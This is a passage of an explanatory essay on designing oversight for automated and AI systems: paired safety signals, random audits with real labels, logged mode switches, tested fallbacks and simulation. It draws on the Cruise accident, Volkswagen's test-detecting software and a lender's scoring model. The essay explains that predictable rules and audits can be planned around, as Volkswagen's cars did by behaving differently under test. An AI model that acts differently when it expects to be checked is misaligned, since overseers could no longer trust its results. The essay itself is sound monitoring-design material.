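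A designer could require two signals to agree that the space under a car is clear before it moves. If each signal wrongly gives the all-clear in 5% of dangerous cases, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 0.25% of them. But the car would also stay still more often when it is safe to move. If each signal raises a false warning in 5% of safe cases, the car would stay still in 9.75% of them. That rate seems acceptable after a collision, but probably not at every traffic light.

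People can also supply an independent signal if their information reaches those who need it. Cruise's remote staff saw and heard much of the accident, but the company's response team first classed it as a minor collision, based on what the remote staff had passed on.

### Random audits with real labels

Regulators had accurate measurements of Volkswagen's cars, but only from test conditions, so testing more cars on the rollers would not have helped. Since every affected car had the software, measuring even one on ordinary roads could have revealed the problem. The settlement with the US government therefore requires Volkswagen to test its cars in normal use with portable equipment.

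For an AI system, the operator can do the equivalent by picking live cases at random after the system has handled them, then obtaining the correct answers. The system can't treat these cases differently, because nobody has chosen them when it handles them. If 10% of decisions break a rule, 30 random cases have a 96% chance of including at least one violation. If 1% do, the operator needs about 300 cases for a similar chance.

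In Policies on Paths, Kaptein and colleagues want policies to give the same result every time, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. But predictable rules are easier to plan around. The operator can resolve this conflict by keeping the rules fixed and choosing at random which cases to audit.

Audits can deter cheating as well as detect it. Suppose faking a score costs nothing, a loan is worth £1,000, and the lender checks 5% of applications and refuses anyone it catches. Cheating still pays unless the penalty exceeds £19,000. If the lender checks half of the applications just above the pass mark, a penalty above £1,000 is enough. It should also check a smaller random sample of all applications, because people may cheat where it doesn't expect them to.

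### Logged switches and tested fallbacks

Every switch should leave a record that reaches the people responsible. On the night of the Cruise accident, staff in San Francisco had a 14-second video that didn't show the car pulling over. Shortly after midnight, they drafted a statement for journalists saying that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 a.m. By then, an engineer had discovered from other data that the car had moved after the impact. An automatic message that the car had switched from stopping to pulling over could have let staff correct the mistake within minutes.

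Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action, the scores, the decision and the policy version in force. They also suggest first running a new policy in a flag-only mode, which logs what the policy would have done but takes no action. The lender could run a new PSI threshold this way for a few months and count the needless switches it would have caused before relying on it. Such logs can contain the same private data that the policies protect, so access to them needs limits.

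A log must also show when the monitor has stopped working. If the lender's weekly check crashes, the lender gets no alarms, just as in a quiet week. The lender should therefore treat a missing reading as an alarm. Kaptein and colleagues similarly argue that if the policy system becomes unavailable, agents should stop by default wherever the law requires a guarantee.

Fallbacks are easy to neglect because they rarely run. To check whether its old scorecard still works, the lender could send it a random 1% of applications even when the main model seems sound. At 400 applications a week, this would produce about 200 scorecard decisions a year, and eventually real outcomes for the loans the scorecard approved. A few applicants would get a worse decision than the main model would have made.

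Rare emergencies need simulation instead. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the same fault could recur. Before the accident, engineers would have had to imagine the event, and some Cruise staff later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. But engineers can test for the fault without reproducing the whole chain of events. They can simulate a person under the car, give the software the wrong impact location, and check whether the car moves.
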